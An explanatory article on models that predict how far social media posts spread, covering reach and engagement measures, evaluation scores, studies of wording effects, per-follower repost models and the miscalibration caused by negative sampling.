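# Predicting how far a social media post will spread, and how far such predictions can be trusted

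## What is predicted, and from what

An influence estimator is a computer model that predicts how far a social media post will spread. It takes in the text of the post and some record of the author's audience, such as who follows the author and what those followers have shared before. It returns a number, usually an estimate of how many accounts will share the post. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since at least 2009, mostly under the name "popularity prediction". *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods that work for tweets, online videos and citations of scientific papers alike.

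Models that predict "influence" on social media nearly always predict sharing. The name is a little misleading, because it suggests that somebody changed their mind.

### One post, four counts

Suppose a librarian with 1,000 followers writes a two-sentence post saying that the council wants to close the branch on Sundays and that the public hearing is on Tuesday. Over the next day, 240 people see the post, 16 of them react in some way that the platform records, and three of those 16 share it. Two people go to the hearing because of the post.

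The 240 people are the post's *reach*, the number of people to whom the platform showed it. Reach differs from the follower count because many followers never open the app while the post is fresh, and strangers may come across it. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) divided the view counts of posts on X (formerly Twitter) by the follower counts of the accounts that posted them. For posts without links, the median was 246 views per 1,000 followers in a set about the war in Ukraine, from the winter of 2022–23, and 56 in a set about the 2024 US election. Posts that linked to a news outlet had much lower medians, 33 and 12. These figures are a rough guide to reach, since the medians pool accounts of every size and a view count may include the same person twice.

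*Engagement* means the recorded reactions: likes, replies, clicks and reposts. The librarian's post has sixteen reactions. Some kinds of reaction are much more common than others. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) counted 324.1 million likes and 56.0 million reposts on 153,704 posts by 1,045 prominent X accounts, or nearly six likes for every repost. The ratio varied widely by type of account, with about thirty likes per repost for gamers and between four and five for politicians. Dividing a good forecast of likes by six therefore does not give a good forecast of reposts.

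A *repost* passes a post on to one's own followers. On Twitter this was called a retweet. Two of the three people who reposted the librarian's post follow the librarian. The third follows one of those two and found the post that way. A *cascade* is a post together with all the reposts that descend from it, and its size is the number of accounts that took part, including the original poster. The librarian's cascade has a size of four.

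*Influence* ordinarily means a change in belief or behaviour that a post causes, and the counts under the post don't measure it. Of the two people the post brought to the hearing, one had liked it and the other had scrolled past but remembered the date. One of the three reposters shared it to mock libraries. Another post could easily get twice as many reposts without bringing anyone to the hearing. Many researchers nonetheless use "influence" to mean cascade size, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*.

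A post reaches people by two routes. One is the *follower network*, the record of who follows whom. A post goes to the author's followers, and each repost carries it to the reposter's followers. The other is the *ranked feed*, in which the platform's software chooses and orders posts, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. X (2026) has published the code of its "For You" feed with a description. The software gathers recent posts from followed accounts, adds posts from the rest of the platform that match the user's history, and runs all of them through one model. For each post, the model predicts the probability of each of several reactions from this user, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, blocking, muting and reporting. The software orders the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights on blocking, muting and reporting.

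So the platform runs its own repost predictor and uses the predictions to help decide who sees the post. An estimator based only on the follower network doesn't account for this, a limitation Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

The ranked feed also makes the data harder to interpret, because a follower who did not repost may have seen the post and ignored it, or may never have seen it. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, therefore model separately what the feed shows each user and whether the user then retweets it. Their data did not directly record views, so they had to estimate them from each user's past retweeting.

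### Most posts go nowhere

Most posts get few reposts, and very large cascades are rare. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, found that fewer than 3% of the cascades in a 2015 Twitter dataset had ten or more retweeters. Zhou and colleagues describe another Twitter dataset in which about 93% of tweets had ten retweets or fewer and 0.114% had 1,000 or more. *Why Do Cascade Sizes Follow a Power-Law?* (Węgrzycki, Pacuk and colleagues, 2017) reports that roughly one in 100,000 Twitter cascades is larger than 10,000.

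This is a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which a few very large values account for much of the total. In the data of Węgrzycki and colleagues, each doubling of size makes a cascade about five times rarer. That is a slow decline compared with most things people measure. Nobody is twice as tall as the average person, but some cascades are a thousand times the average size.

Reach is similarly skewed. For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) collected the view counts of 21,685 tweets about half an hour after posting. The median was 7 views and the mean was 46.2. About 0.5% of the tweets had more than 1,000 views, and 15.6% had none.

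Averages can mislead when the distribution has a heavy tail. If 97 of 100 posts get no reposts, two get five and one gets 990, the average is ten. A model that always predicts ten matches the average but is wrong about every post. A model that always predicts zero is right about 97 posts but misses the widely shared one, which is the most important to predict. Real data can be nearly as lopsided. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction*, looked at threads that were still growing after half an hour in a Reddit forum on futurology. These threads ended with a mean of 124.8 posts and comments, and a median of 14.

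### From a text to a number

An estimator usually has three steps, and Zhao and colleagues use all three on data from the Chinese platform Weibo.

First, a sentence-embedding model converts the post's text into a list of 512 numbers. The model is a neural network that gives sentences of similar meaning similar lists. For example, "The library may close on Sundays" and "No more Sunday opening at our branch" should get similar lists, although they share few words.

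The *repost probability* is the chance that a given user reposts a given post by a given author. Zhao and colleagues learn a list of numbers for every user from past reposts. They then combine the lists for the follower, the author and the post, and scale the result to between 0 and 1. A follower who often reposts news about local services might get 0.05, while one who follows the librarian for the cat pictures might get 0.001.

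The last step adds up the reposts. If each of the 1,000 followers had a repost probability of 0.002, one would expect two direct reposts, but the reposters' own followers can repost too. Zhao and colleagues therefore simulate the spread. Their program randomly decides which of the author's followers repost, according to each one's probability, then does the same for the followers of the new reposters, and stops when a round adds nobody. Because the result of a single run depends on chance, they average 20 runs. For example, four runs that ended with 1, 1, 3 and 15 accounts would give an estimate of 5.

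*Designed to Spread* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2025) stops after the second step. Its score is the average probability that members of a chosen audience will pass the post on, when the post starts from the member who gives the highest average. This is also called an influence score, although it is a probability and Zhao and colleagues' score is a number of accounts. Other models skip the individual followers and predict cascade size directly from summary facts, such as the follower count.

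### Before posting or after

A *forecast before posting* uses only information available before anyone has reacted. An *early-growth forecast* extrapolates from the first reactions. Sahu and colleagues, for example, predict the final state of a Bluesky thread from its first 2, 10 or 20 minutes. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) combines the poster's follower count with the growth in engagement between the first two hourly readings.

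Early growth is a powerful signal, but a forecast based on it assumes, as Martin and colleagues put it, that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today." A forecast made before posting relies instead on the post itself and who wrote it. A librarian comparing two drafts can use only this second kind, because the drafts have no early growth to measure.

Pfeffer and colleagues found that the median tweet collected half of its first-day views within about 80 minutes. A forecast that uses the first hour of views therefore has less left to predict, because a good part of the spread has already happened. Its accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a forecast made without early views.

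### Scoring a forecast

Researchers grade these models with half a dozen scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*R-squared* scores predictions of size by the share of the variance that the model explains. If four posts get 0, 2, 4 and 10 reposts, the average is 4, and predicting 4 every time gives squared errors of 16, 4, 0 and 36, which add up to 56. A model that predicts 2, 2, 4 and 6 has squared errors that add up to 20, so its R-squared is 1 − 20/56, or about 0.64. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. The largest post accounts for 16 of the model's 20 points of error, and when the distribution of sizes has a heavy tail, one viral post can determine the score.

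For that reason many researchers use the *squared error on logarithms*, which measures misses as ratios. Predicting 10 reposts for a post that gets 100 is an error of 1 on a base-10 scale, and so is predicting 1,000 for a post that gets 10,000. The drawback is that the second miss, of 9,000 reposts, counts no more than the first, of 90. Because zero has no logarithm, Sahu and colleagues add one to every count before taking logarithms.

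*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the predicted and actual sizes. If three posts get 0, 5 and 300 reposts and the model predicts 1, 2 and 3, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. If the model predicts 1, 3 and 2, the correlation is 0.5.

Other scores suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given follower will repost. Suppose 10 of 1,000 followers repost, and a model flags 20 followers, 5 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged followers who reposted, here 5 of 20, or 25%. *Recall* is the share of reposters whom the model flagged, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The F1 score, an average of the two that leans towards the lower, is 0.33. Plain accuracy would be of little use here, because a model that flags nobody is right about 990 of the 1,000 followers.

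*AUC* ("area under the curve") does not require flagging any cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two reposters score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-reposters score 0.5 and 0.1. The reposter scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

Finally, *calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed rates, so that about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. A model that gives each of 1,000 followers a 1% chance of reposting is perfectly calibrated if ten of them repost, but it doesn't help identify those ten. The opposite failure, ranking followers well but getting their probabilities wrong, is worse for an influence estimator. If a model's probabilities correctly add up to ten direct reposts and each is multiplied by ten, the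 order of the followers and the AUC stay the same as long as no probability goes above 1. But the last step of the design now starts from a hundred direct reposts. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC on single reposts and still lead to a very wrong total.

### Who wants the number

Which score matters depends on who uses the prediction. Authors mostly want to choose between drafts, so they only need the drafts ranked correctly. Before they pay, advertisers want to know how much attention a message will get. Sahu and colleagues note that platforms use forecasts for recommendation, advertising and deciding where to send moderators. An early-growth forecast may be good enough for directing moderators. Researchers of misinformation want to know what would slow a false story down. Pisani and colleagues, for example, used their model to compare advance warnings about manipulation, reminders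 to think about accuracy, and a switch to a chronological feed.

In a 2025 paper, Qian and colleagues also use their influence score to train a system that writes text. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score higher. A small network chooses edits, such as adding more emotion or practical advice, and the language model GPT-4, which is not itself changed by the training, carries them out. The network's reward depends on how much the edits raise the predicted influence and how close the text stays to its original meaning.

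*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes training a language model with a reward from a second model, which was fitted to past click rates on Facebook advertisements. The reward measures clicks per showing, not spread, and clicks are used as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. *RLNVR* (2025) uses recorded engagement as the reward, scaled against each user's usual level, and warns that a model trained on engagement alone may learn to write clickbait.

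## What the wording of a post reveals

An estimator can turn a post into numbers in several ways, and the choice matters because some of these numbers mostly describe the post's subject rather than its wording.

### From words to numbers

The simplest method counts words. Suppose the librarian's post reads "The council wants to close the branch on Sundays. The public hearing is on Tuesday." A word-count model records 3 for "the", 2 for "on", 1 for each other word in the post, and 0 for the rest of its vocabulary. It ignores word order, so "the council sued the library" and "the library sued the council" get the same counts. Counting pairs of neighbouring words recovers some of the order. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, kept the words and neighbouring pairs that occurred more than ten times in their tweets, giving 7,663 counts per tweet. During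 training, the model gives each count a weight, which is positive if the word or pair tends to come with more reposts and negative if it tends to come with fewer.

Researchers can also choose in advance which features of a post might matter and measure those. Tan and colleagues defined 39 by hand, including tweet length, number of verbs, requests such as "please" and "retweet", number of positive and negative words, readability, and resemblance to *New York Times* headlines. With only 1,000 training examples, these features gave better predictions than the thousands of word counts, but the word counts soon did better as the training data grew.

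Hand-made features are easy to interpret, but they can be crude. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) used a standard word list that counts "like" and "pretty" as positive emotion, so a headline that calls something "pretty awful" scores as both positive and negative.

Newer models mostly use sentence embeddings, which, unlike word counts, can match texts that say the same thing in different words. In *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026) turn each Reddit post's title into a list of 768 numbers. They split the body into 400-character pieces, turn each piece into another list of 768 numbers, and average the lists. The model then combines the title and body lists with facts such as the hour of posting and the size of the forum.

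None of the 768 numbers stands for "asks a question" or "sounds angry", so it is hard to tell which part of the text moved the forecast. Comparing drafts is also hard, because two drafts of the library post mean nearly the same thing and a general-purpose embedding gives them nearly the same numbers. Posts about libraries and posts about football get very different numbers, so the model can learn from the subject much more easily than from the phrasing.

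### A phrase that only looks effective

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, a national newspaper wrote 100, which average 50 reposts each whatever their wording. Small accounts wrote the other 900, which average one repost each. The phrase "sources say" appears in 40 of the newspaper's posts and 10 of the small accounts' posts.

The 50 posts with the phrase average (40 × 50 + 10 × 1) / 50 = 40.2 reposts, and the 950 posts without it average 4.1. A model trained only on the text will correctly learn that posts with "sources say" get about ten times as many reposts. But the phrase doesn't cause the difference, because neither the newspaper nor the small accounts get more reposts when they use it. If the librarian writes "Sources say the branch may close on Sundays", the model's forecast will rise sharply even though the phrase won't increase the reposts.

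Statisticians call this *confounding*, because a third factor, here the size of the account, affects both the wording and the spread. Topic and timing can also be confounders. The word "earthquake" predicts reposts in the hours after an earthquake, but adding it to a post about library hours would not make that post spread further.

Adding the follower count to the model would fix the newspaper example but not the general problem, since a model can adjust only for what somebody recorded. Gligorić and colleagues point out that an author's skill is hard to observe, that a well-known author gets attention regardless of quality, and that the picture beside a headline may attract more clicks than the headline.

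This matters mainly to people deciding what to write. Someone who only wants a forecast can still use "sources say" as a sign that a post will spread.

### Same author, same link

Twitter users often post the same link twice in different words. Tan and colleagues collected 1.77 million such pairs, which come close to an experiment because the author and topic stay fixed while the wording changes.

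The second tweet might do worse because it came second. To check, Tan and colleagues used another 632,000 pairs in which the two texts differed only in spacing. When the author had more than 5,000 followers and the second tweet followed within 12 hours, the two copies got about the same number of retweets on average. They therefore kept only the differently worded pairs that met both conditions. From these, they dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept the pairs with the largest gaps, at least 10 retweets in favour of the second tweet or 15 in favour of the first. This left 11,404 pairs.

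The task is to predict which tweet in a pair got more retweets, and random guessing would be right half the time. In a test on 100 pairs, 106 people were right 61.3% of the time on average. The best model, which combined word counts with the hand-made features, was right 66.5% of the time, and 65.6% of the time on 1,770 new pairs by other authors.

Tan and colleagues also trained a conventional model on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in a large collection, including follower count and time of posting as inputs. It told the two groups apart with 98.8% accuracy, but was only about 55% accurate on the matched pairs. Retraining it without the follower count did not help. Nearly all of what it had learned was useless for choosing between two wordings. The words it most strongly associated with retweets included "teen", "fans" and "bieber", which reflect the audience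 more than good phrasing.

In the matched pairs, the more successful tweets were longer, contained more nouns and verbs, and more often asked people to share. Their language was also closer to that of Twitter as a whole and to that of the author's earlier tweets. In their second attempts, authors tended to add "you" and mentions of other users, neither of which helped.

The 66.5% probably overstates how well the model would do on typical pairs, because pairs with large gaps should be easier to predict. It also measures only how often the model picks the winner, not how many retweets a better wording would add. The tweets in a pair are not perfectly matched, either. One of the words that counted most against a tweet was "icymi" ("in case you missed it"). As Tan and colleagues note, it tends to mark a repeat of older news, and people may prefer to retweet the earlier version. If so, deleting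 the word would not solve the problem.

### Headlines shown at random

In a randomised test, the author does not choose when to post each version. Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, ran tens of thousands of these tests between January 2013 and April 2015. The site showed each visitor to its home page one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random, and counted the clicks. The company later opened its archive to researchers.

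*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of the tests, covering 53,699 headlines shown more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Since the average click rate was 1.39%, a negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 showings. Words expressing sadness raised the rate, words expressing joy or fear lowered it, and words expressing anger made no clear difference.

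Gligorić and colleagues used the same archive to test how well wording predicts which of two headlines will get the higher click rate. They fitted a model with eleven simple features to a pilot sample, then tested it on 24,333 new pairs of headlines. It picked the better headline 54.4% of the time, and no more than 58.3% of the time even among pairs with larger gaps in click rate. Headlines tended to do better if they were longer or used negative words, "I" or "she", and worse if they used "we".

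The result shows that a short list of general features captures very little of the difference in click rates between headlines. The choice of headline can still matter. In one pair from the archive, with the same article and picture, one headline had a click rate of 12.3% and the other 5.5%.

Upworthy randomly assigned whole headlines, not single words, and an editor who wrote "awful" into one headline probably changed other things about it too. The 2.3% is therefore the average advantage of headlines with one more negative word. Adding "awful" to a finished headline may not produce the same gain.

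Matias (2024), one of the archive's creators, reported that 22% of the tests, run from June 2013 to January 2014, were probably not properly randomised. The likely cause was a cache, a store of ready-made pages, that served everyone the same headline for a while and then switched to the next. Both research teams repeated their analyses without these tests and got nearly identical results.

The larger limitation is that Upworthy counted clicks, which are private, unlike reposts. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why fear and anger, which other researchers have linked to sharing, did not raise the click rate.

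### One video, many titles

Different people often post the same picture or video on Reddit under different titles, which allows another comparison. For *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts from 2018 to 2022 that linked to YouTube videos. They paired posts that appeared in the same forum within half an hour of each other, and kept pairs in which one post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was at least double the other's and at least 20 points higher.

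They then trained the language model BERT to pick the winner from the titles alone. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without such training. The higher accuracy than the 66.5% of Tan and colleagues is not evidence that wording has a larger effect.

Only 1,883 of the roughly 86,000 pairs share the same video. Most of the rest come from a set that Hu and colleagues built to bring out the role of the title, by choosing cases in which the winning post linked to the *less* viewed video or to one with equal views. This selection also makes it possible to predict the winner well without using the titles. On the combined test data, always picking the more viewed video was right 25.6% of the time, so always picking the less viewed one would be right about 74% of the time, which is as good as BERT. Titles often reveal whether a video features somebody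 famous, so BERT may have learned some of this rule.

BERT scored 73.4% on a fairer test, which used pairs of different videos in the same category whose view counts differed by less than a factor of two. But a title still shows what the video is about, which the person posting it can't change by rewording the title. Hu and colleagues found that the words BERT weighted most heavily included band names in the Korean pop forum and players' names in the basketball forum.

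### Moral and emotional words

The best-known claim about wording and reposts comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They counted "moral-emotional" words, which carry both a moral judgement and a feeling, in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called "moral contagion". They adjusted for follower count, verified status, and links or media in the tweet, but did not compare tweets by the same author on the same story.

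In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced these results on the original 313,002 tweets, then applied the same method to six other collections. Moral-emotional words were associated with more retweets in two collections, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller report into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They were associated with 9% fewer retweets in the #MeToo collection and had no clear relationship with retweets in the other three. With the original study's adjustments, the COVID-19 effect shrank from 15% to a statistically insignificant 1%.

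Burton and colleagues also ran a deliberately absurd test, counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six collections, and in five of the six the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words did. Length may well be part of the explanation, since longer tweets contain more of most letters. The letters themselves are an implausible cause of retweets, so a method that finds "XYZ contagion" this easily cannot, by itself, establish moral contagion.

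The correlation has since held up fairly well. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study on 849,266 messages, with a preregistered plan, and found 15% more shares per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) reports 10 to 17% more shares per word for posts by American news outlets on Twitter and Facebook.

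This answers one half of the criticism by showing that the pattern is not limited to three collections of tweets. But repeating a correlation does not remove its confounders. If people use moral-emotional words when something outrageous has happened, and news of outrageous events spreads whatever the wording, then every new collection will show the same pattern. Burton and colleagues accept that moral contagion may be real and mention laboratory work that supports it, but they object to resting the case on observational data alone.

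In the Upworthy tests, which were randomised, moral words *lowered* the click rate. People may like to be seen sharing moral outrage but not particularly want to read it, or moral words may not cause much sharing either. A randomised test that counted reposts could distinguish between these explanations.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers detect moral language. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the nine collections used in 2017 and 2021, using a language model instead of a word list to identify moral content, a broader category than moral-emotional words. For gun control, the ratio of retweets associated with moral content rose from 0.98, or no effect, to 3.73. For same-sex marriage it stayed just below 1. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether both ratios refer to the same unit, such as one extra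 word or a whole post, so part of the increase may come from a difference in units. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that the 12% figure holds in general.

### Other platforms, other years

The three matched or randomised comparisons agree on some features and disagree on others.

| Feature of the text | Retweets (Tan and colleagues) | Headline clicks (Gligorić and colleagues) | Reddit scores (Hu and colleagues) |
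|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | More | More | More |
| Negative words or tone | More | More | More on some measures |
| Positive words or tone | More | No clear effect | Measures conflict |
| Easier to read | Slightly more | No clear effect | Less |
| "I" and "me" | No clear effect | More | Not tested separately |
| "A" and "an" | More | More | Not tested |

Greater length is the most consistent predictor of wider spread, probably because longer texts say more. All three kinds of text were short, however, so this doesn't show that very long posts would spread further. Positive words helped in the matched tweets but were associated with 2 to 11% fewer shares in the news outlets' posts. Negative words were associated with 5 to 8% more shares for those outlets, except for conservative outlets on Facebook, where they were associated with about 2% fewer.

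For a given author and topic, the average effect of any one general feature is small. If the whole 12% increase for a moral-emotional word were causal, the librarian who got three reposts could expect about 3.4 with one more such word, and it would take hundreds of posts to tell that difference from luck. A publisher with millions of readers might reasonably care about an increase of that size. A specific rewrite can do much better than the average, as the Upworthy pair shows, but it is hard to tell from these features beforehand which rewrites will.

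Rules about wording can also stop working over time. Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. Somvanshi and colleagues found that adding the year of each post, from 2021 to 2023, to their model improved its forecasts more than adding the topics trending on Wikipedia. They attribute this to changing norms of engagement. The year could also have helped simply because people voted more in some years than in others, since the study used the same threshold for a "viral" post in all three years.

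Tan and colleagues could treat a difference in retweets between matched tweets as a difference in readers' reactions because Twitter then showed tweets in strict chronological order. X now orders its main feed by predicted reactions, so a change of wording can alter who sees a post as well as how they react. The 2014 results cover only readers' reactions, and only for accounts with more than 5,000 followers, five times as many as the librarian has.

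## Estimating who in the audience will repost

Readers can respond differently to the same wording, so an influence estimator needs a separate repost probability for each follower, not just the wording's average effect. For example, news about the library's Sunday opening may matter to a follower who takes children there at weekends but bore one who lives in another town.

### Counting past reposts

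The simplest way to estimate a repost probability is to count past reposts. If a follower has reposted 4 of the librarian's last 200 posts, the estimate for the next post is 2%.

Counting past reposts ignores what the next post says, so two drafts get the same estimate. It also requires a history that most pairs of users don't have. The retweet record used in *Characterizing Social Media Behavior under Limited Observability* (Wang and Wang, 2026) has 1.56 million users and 1.11 million pairs with a retweet between them, an average of only 1.4 retweet partners per user. A follower who has never reposted the librarian gets an estimate of zero, which is probably too low.

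Neural networks can fill such gaps by learning from other users in similar positions. *DeepInf* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) predicts whether a user will repost based on which nearby accounts in the network have already done so. For each user, it samples a neighbourhood of 50 accounts, describes each account's place in the network with 64 numbers, and marks the accounts that have reposted. The model learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It reached an AUC of 0.827 on Weibo and 0.802 on Twitter, compared with 0.771 and 0.781 for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

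DeepInf did not use the post's text in these tests. It also needs data on who has already reposted, so it can't make a forecast before the post is published. Qiu and colleagues kept only users with at least three neighbours who had reposted, and these users made up less than 9% of the Weibo cases. Most of the librarian's followers would fall into the group that was left out.

### One formula for follower, author and text

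In their 2025 estimator, Zhao and colleagues bring the text in. Their formula for the repost probability is

p = sigmoid(x_rᵀ diag(x_c) x_u)

Here x_r is a list of 32 numbers for the follower who might repost (the recipient), and x_c and x_u are lists of the same length for the post's content and its author. The notation with ᵀ and diag means multiplying the first numbers of the three lists together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding up the 32 products. The sigmoid function turns the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives 50%, −3 gives 4.7% and −5 gives 0.7%.

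Each user's numbers start out random. A small neural network reduces the post's 512 numbers from the sentence-embedding model to 32. The sentence embedding stays fixed during training, while the users' numbers and the small networks are adjusted so that the formula gives high values for past reposts and low values for followers who did not repost.

Suppose each list had only three numbers. The librarian's list is (2, 1, 1), and one follower's is (1, 2, −1). A draft about the Sunday closure has the list (−1, −1, 1). Multiplying the three lists position by position gives −2, −2 and −1, which add up to −5, so the follower's estimated chance of reposting is 0.7%. A second draft also mentions the library's cat, which changes its list to (−1, 0, 1). The products are now −2, 0 and −1, and the estimated chance rises to 4.7%.

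Another follower has the list (1, −2, −1). This follower's sums are −1 without the cat and −3 with it, so the chance falls from 27% to 4.7%. A model that uses only the text has to give each draft a single score, but with this formula the same edit can raise one follower's chance and lower another's, so the best draft depends on who follows the author.

The formula also gives the same probability when the follower and the author are swapped, an odd property that Zhao and colleagues do not discuss. This happens because the same small network processes both users' numbers, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. The formula therefore treats a fan as exactly as likely to repost a given text from a film star as the star is to repost it from the fan. The later simulation partly corrects this by passing posts only from an account to its followers, but the problem remains when two people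 follow each other.

To test the estimator, Zhao and colleagues simulated the spread of real Weibo posts and compared the simulated reposters with the actual ones. They then repeated the test with simpler probabilities. One version gave every follower the same chance of reposting, between 10% and 60%. Another set the chance at one divided by the user's number of connections, on the theory that people who follow many accounts repost less from each. The estimator's learned probabilities gave the best F1 score.

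Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that content matters for the spread. But unlike the simpler versions, their model both uses the text and learns something about each user. A fair test of the text would compare the full model with one that has the user lists but no content list. The fixed probabilities were also weak baselines, since even the lowest, 10%, is fifty times the share of the librarian's followers who reposted directly (0.2%).

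Zhao and colleagues also used unusual data. They started with the people who wrote the 20 most reposted posts, then twice expanded the group by adding the people who had reposted its members or whom its members had reposted. They kept only posts with at least five reposts inside this group, a rule that would have excluded the librarian's post, which had three. This left 13,863 users and 6,112 posts.

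### Predicting without a follower network

Researchers often can't get a record of who follows whom, and the 2025 estimator by Qian and colleagues doesn't need one. It represents each user as a list of numbers, the average of the embeddings of that user's past posts and shares. A neural network takes the numbers for two users and a text, and returns the probability that the second user will retweet or reply after seeing the text from the first. Because a user's numbers are computed from past posts, the model can make predictions for users who were not in the training data, unlike Zhao and colleagues' model, which has to learn each user's list of numbers during training.

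Qian and colleagues trained the network on tweets about the 2024 Olympics and about recent films. On new tweets and new users, it reached an AUC of 0.904 for the Olympics and 0.919 for films.

The score for a text is the audience's average probability from the best starting point. If the average is 0.30 when the text starts from Ann, 0.42 from Ben and 0.35 from Cleo, the score is 0.42. Authors rarely want to know this, because someone like the librarian can't choose to have the text start from Ben.

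Taking the highest value also favours overestimates. Suppose 100 possible starters all have a true average of 0.40, and the model's estimates are off by about 0.05 in either direction, independently of one another. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.53. Larger audiences offer more chances for a large overestimate, so they will tend to get higher scores even if the text suits them no better.

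The AUCs are high, but their meaning depends on which pairs of users counted as positive examples. Qian and colleagues counted a pair if one user wrote a tweet and the other retweeted or replied to it. They also counted any two users who had each retweeted or replied to the same tweet, even if neither had seen it from the other.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are the three people who reposted the librarian's post. Ann and Ben got it from the librarian, and Cleo got it from Ann. The labelling rule pairs the librarian with each of the three, and each of the three with both of the others, which produces nine positive examples. Only three of the nine are real transmissions, in which one person passed the post to the other. With 50 reactors, the rule produces 2,500 positive examples, and at most 50 of them are real transmissions if each reactor got the post from one person.

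So the network mostly learns which people react to the same things. That is useful, but it is not the same as the probability that Ben will repost something because Ann did.

Qian and colleagues also tested the final score by comparing each tweet's score for its own audience with its score for the audience of a different tweet. For the Olympics, the scores averaged 0.76 for the tweet's own audience and 0.53 for the other audience. For films, the averages were 0.79 and 0.45. The two groups of scores overlapped little, and the researchers conclude that the indicator "accurately predicts diffusion outcomes".

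The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the score can be used to identify which group of people a tweet suits. This is not trivial, since all the tweets in a set shared a broad subject. But a tweet's "own audience" consisted of its author and the people who had reacted to it, so nobody in it had seen the tweet and scrolled past. A tweet with three reactors can also pass the test as easily as one with 3,000. Testing whether higher scores go with wider spread would require comparing the scores with retweet counts.

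### Leaving out most of the non-reposters

Most followers don't repost any given post, so the training data could easily contain hundreds of non-reposters for every reposter. Researchers usually discard most of the non-reposters at random, a form of *negative sampling*. This saves computing time and keeps the model from learning mainly to predict that nobody will repost.

Negative sampling does not change the AUC much, because a random subset of the non-reposters ranks against the reposters in about the same way as the full set. But the sampling makes the predicted probabilities much too high.

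Zhao and colleagues' training data included all the reposters of each post and two randomly chosen followers who had not reposted it. If 5 of a post's 1,000 followers repost it, the true rate is 0.5%, but the rate in the training data is five out of seven, or 71%. Every post had at least five reposts, so none could have a rate below 71% in the training data. Their description could also mean that they kept two non-reposters for each reposter, which would make the rate 33%, still more than sixty times the true rate in this example.

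The model will learn these inflated rates because it is trained to make its predictions match the data. Qian and colleagues' network will too, because they cut the negative examples to about the number of positive ones.

There is a simple correction. Let *w* be the share of non-reposters kept, here 2 of 995, or about 0.002. The true odds of a repost are 5 to 995, and the odds in the training data are 5 to 2. Multiplying the second by *w* gives the first. If p′ is the model's probability, the corrected probability is

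p = wp′ / (1 − p′ + wp′)

For p′ = 5/7, this gives 0.5%, as it should. Liu (2026) gives an equivalent formula in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* and notes that it suits random discarding but not methods that create artificial examples of the rarer class.

The correction does more than shrink every probability by the same factor:

| Model's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
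| 71% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 99% | 16.6% |

Predictions of 90% and 99% look close before the correction, but the second follower is about nine times as likely to repost as the first. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) reports a real case of the same effect, in which correction lowered the highest prediction of one model from 0.984 to 0.649 and that of another from 0.952 to 0.373.

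Correction can change which draft looks better. Suppose the librarian has only two followers. The model gives both of them a 90% chance of reposting draft A. For draft B, it gives one a 99% chance and the other 50%. Before correction, draft A has the higher average, 90% against 74.5%. After correction, the expected number of reposts is 0.036 for draft A and 0.168 for draft B, nearly five times as many. Using the uncorrected probabilities would therefore lead to the wrong choice, even though they rank the followers correctly for each draft.

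Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues describe a correction. If they made none, their probabilities are far too high, and adding or averaging them can rank texts in the wrong order. This is an inference from how they built their training data, since neither team reports testing calibration.

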